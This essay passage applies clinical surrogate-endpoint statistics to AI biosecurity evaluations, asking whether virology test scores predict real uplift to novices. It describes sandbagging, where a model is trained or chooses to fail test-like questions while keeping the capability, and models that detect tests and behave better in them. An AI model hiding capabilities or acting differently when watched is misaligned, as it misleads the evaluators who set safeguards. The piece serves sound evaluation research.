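In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set out what it would take for a surrogate to stand in for an outcome. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. Let λ be the death rate at time t, S the history of the surrogate up to that time, and Z the treatment. The condition is

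λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

For a binary outcome Y, the equivalent is P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S). If it had held for the heart drugs, a patient whose extra beats had stopped would have had the same chance of dying whether the beats stopped because of a drug or on their own.

Prentice adds that the surrogate must be related to the outcome. Otherwise, patients' shoe size would qualify as a surrogate in a trial of a drug that did nothing. He also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. How much people smoke might be a good surrogate for lung cancer when comparing anti-smoking lessons, but it would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent the cancer.

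For an AI developer, the treatment is a change in how it trains a model. S is the virology score, and Y is whether a novice succeeds with the model's help. Prentice's condition requires that two models with the same score give novices the same chance of success, even if one got its score through the training change.

Suppose that a model's true chance of success is 0.01 times its ability, and that scores have always equaled ability, so evaluators forecast the chance of success as 0.01 times the score. A developer has a model whose ability and score are both 60. The developer then trains the model to do badly on questions that look like the test, and its score falls to 30 while its ability stays at 60.

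| Model | Ability | Score | Forecast | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, weaker model | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| New model before the training | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New model trained to fail the test | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| New model with the knowledge really removed | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Three of these models score 30, but one is twice as useful to a novice as forecast, and nobody could tell which one from the scores. The forecasting rule may have been right about every previous model, because no previous developer had trained against the test.

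Real training changes would probably do some of each. If the ability fell to 50 and the score to 30, the developer would think the chance of success had halved from 0.60 to 0.30, when it had only fallen to 0.50.

### Predicting outcomes and predicting the effects of changes

Prentice's condition is very strict. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, describes it as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Statisticians now often ask separately whether patients who do better on the surrogate have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Answering the second question requires results from many randomised trials.

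Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, show that a measure can predict patients' outcomes without reliably predicting how treatments affect those outcomes. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery, those whose cancer responded completely had less than half the rate of relapse or other serious events (hazard ratio 0.44). But the treatments' effects on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those events (95% interval 0 to 25%).

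Part of the explanation is that patients with milder disease tend to do better on both measures, whatever the treatment. The same could easily be true of AI models if general competence raises both virology scores and uplift. Scores and uplift would then be correlated in any ordinary comparison of models, but lowering a model's score might not make it less dangerous.

Surrogates sometimes pass both tests. In eight trials of drugs for another group of breast cancer patients, the treatments' effects on survival without a relapse explained 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival. Using this surrogate could roughly halve the time to a result, because it takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

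But a strong relation between a surrogate and an outcome can weaken with time. Buyse and colleagues give an example from advanced colorectal cancer, where researchers used the time until the disease got worse as a surrogate for survival. In ten early trials, effects on the surrogate explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. The surrogate still measured the same thing, and Buyse and colleagues connect the weaker relation to the better treatments that patients could by then get after their disease had progressed. Similarly, a virology score could lose much of its predictive value because novices have acquired better tools, even if nobody has altered the test or trained models to score well on it.

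### Models that recognise tests

Predictions can also fail if models behave differently when they detect a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect recent evidence from AI companies that this happens. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in its models' internal activity on about 26% of problems from a popular software-engineering benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

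A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it, and Anthropic did not measure behaviour at the same time. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, provide stronger evidence. After training meant to reduce covert misbehaviour, models misbehaved less but also reasoned more about whether they were in a test. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and decreased when they added it. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the models' awareness of being tested.

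Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings like ordinary use. Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, which is above the limit. Running more tests of the same kind would estimate the 5% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the other 20 points.

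Mixing test-like and realistic cases doesn't show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use if the evaluator reports only an average. With equal numbers of each, a model that misbehaves in all real use but never in tests would score 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

A constant gap between models' behaviour in tests and in real use would do little harm to a forecast, for the same reason that consistently weak prompting does little harm. The forecast could go wrong if newer models recognise tests more often, because an evaluator who fitted it to models that couldn't tell tests from real use would have no past cases from which to estimate the correction.

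Most of this evidence concerns how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. A model can't fake a success by recognising the test unless it also finds the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that passing a test still shows that a model can do the task, at least under the test's conditions. A claim that it can't do something is much less reliable, because a model that recognises a weapons test might deliberately fail it.

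Making tests more realistic should help. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, models flagged simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as they flagged real ones. Realistic tests are harder to make for weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no counterpart in ordinary use to be compared with. Requests for help building a pandemic virus nearly fall into this category, since real ones are very rare and an evaluator can't observe what a successful one leads to.

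### Re-estimating the relation

People who judge evaluations by their predictions can reasonably reply that the relation doesn't need to be permanent. They can keep running trials, compare each forecast with the result, and update their estimate of the relation whenever a forecast is wrong. The doctors who found that the colorectal cancer surrogate had weakened did this.

Large breaks are also quick to detect if the task isn't too hard. If 20 novices try the task with the model that has a forecast success rate of 0.30 and a true rate of 0.60, there is an 87% chance that ten or more will succeed, compared with about 5% if the forecast were right. A developer could run a check of that size for every major model. It would be much less useful on a task like Active Site's core sequence, where hardly anyone succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a success rate was 10% instead of the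 forecast 5%, the developer would need about 150 people.

Re-estimating the relation is harder when models change faster than trials produce results. With one trial a year and a new model every three months, four models could come out before anyone noticed that the relation no longer held. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate them well. SecureBio points out that evaluators can link an old benchmark to its replacement by running some models on both, but concedes that benchmark turnover limits how thoroughly anyone can validate a benchmark before retiring it.

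Collecting more outcomes helps only if researchers have something to compare them with. About one in 13 heart attack survivors given encainide or flecainide died within ten months. A doctor might well have attributed those deaths to the patients' disease, but comparison with a placebo group made the harm obvious. Likewise, a developer that watched what people did with its model without a comparison might never learn that the relation between evaluation results and outcomes had changed.

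The most serious problem is irreversible harm that occurs before the correction. Fleming and DeMets describe flosequinan, a heart failure drug that American regulators approved because it improved patients' ability to exercise. As a condition of approval, they required the company to complete a trial of the drug's effect on deaths. In the trial, the drug raised the risk of death by 43%. The system worked in that the company withdrew the drug, but some patients had presumably died of it by then.

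Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, want regulators to use conditional approvals of this kind more often. A developer could do something similar by offering a model only through its own servers while a confirmatory trial runs. It could then withdraw the model or tighten the safeguards if needed, which it could not do after publishing the weights. But if the first clear sign of a broken relation would be an engineered epidemic, updating the line afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

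### Evidence that a relation is stable

The most direct evidence would come from models that reached the same score in different ways. Researchers could run uplift trials with some ordinary models and some that developers had retrained to know less virology, then fit

Y = β₀ + β₁S + β₂Z

Here Y is the novices' success rate, S is the model's score, and Z is 1 for a retrained model and 0 for an ordinary one. Prentice's condition requires β₂ to be zero. In the example of the model trained to fail its test, β₂ is 0.30. As with uplift itself, a statistically insignificant result would not be enough to show that the condition holds. The researchers would need an equivalence test to rule out any value of β₂ large enough to matter.

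A developer that wants to know whether retraining works also needs researchers to test several models before and after retraining and check whether larger falls in the score go with larger falls in uplift. Weir and Taylor describe a useful way to report the result, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate (here, the score) that would justify predicting any effect on the outcome (uplift). Suppose each point off the score lowers uplift by 0.3 percentage points on average, and predictions for a single model can be wrong by 6 percentage points either way. The score would then have to fall by more than 20 points before the developer could conclude that uplift had fallen at all.

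The changes in such a study should be as varied as possible. Buyse and colleagues warn that a relation established with existing drugs may not hold for a drug that works in a new way. Similarly, ten models that had all been retrained in the same way would be poor evidence about a new method. Users and tools should vary too, so some trials should involve experienced people, and some should allow better software than participants in earlier trials had.

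Evaluators can also run checks that don't need a laboratory. They can write new questions and see whether a model does as well on them as on the old ones, which would reveal leaks and some kinds of training against the test. They can also ask an independent team to get the highest score it can from each model, with extra training if necessary, and see whether the gap between that score and the standard one stays about the same from model to model.

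Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend looking for the effects of test recognition by giving a model the same tasks in a test-like form and in a form that resembles ordinary use. People who don't know which is which should try to tell the two forms apart. The evaluators should also try several versions of ordinary use, in case the result depends on one questionable choice. For biology, they could use harmless laboratory problems, which people do bring to chatbots. A small difference between the two forms on those problems would be reassuring, although a model might still treat questions about dangerous viruses differently.

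Even a large programme of trials would leave a lot of uncertainty. The eight breast cancer trials in which the surrogate did well included 21,480 patients, yet the 95% interval for the share of variation explained still ran from 67% to 100%. No uplift trial so far has compared a model with a retrained copy of itself. The proposed experiment in which novices use either a strong model or a copy without its virology knowledge would be the first to do so.
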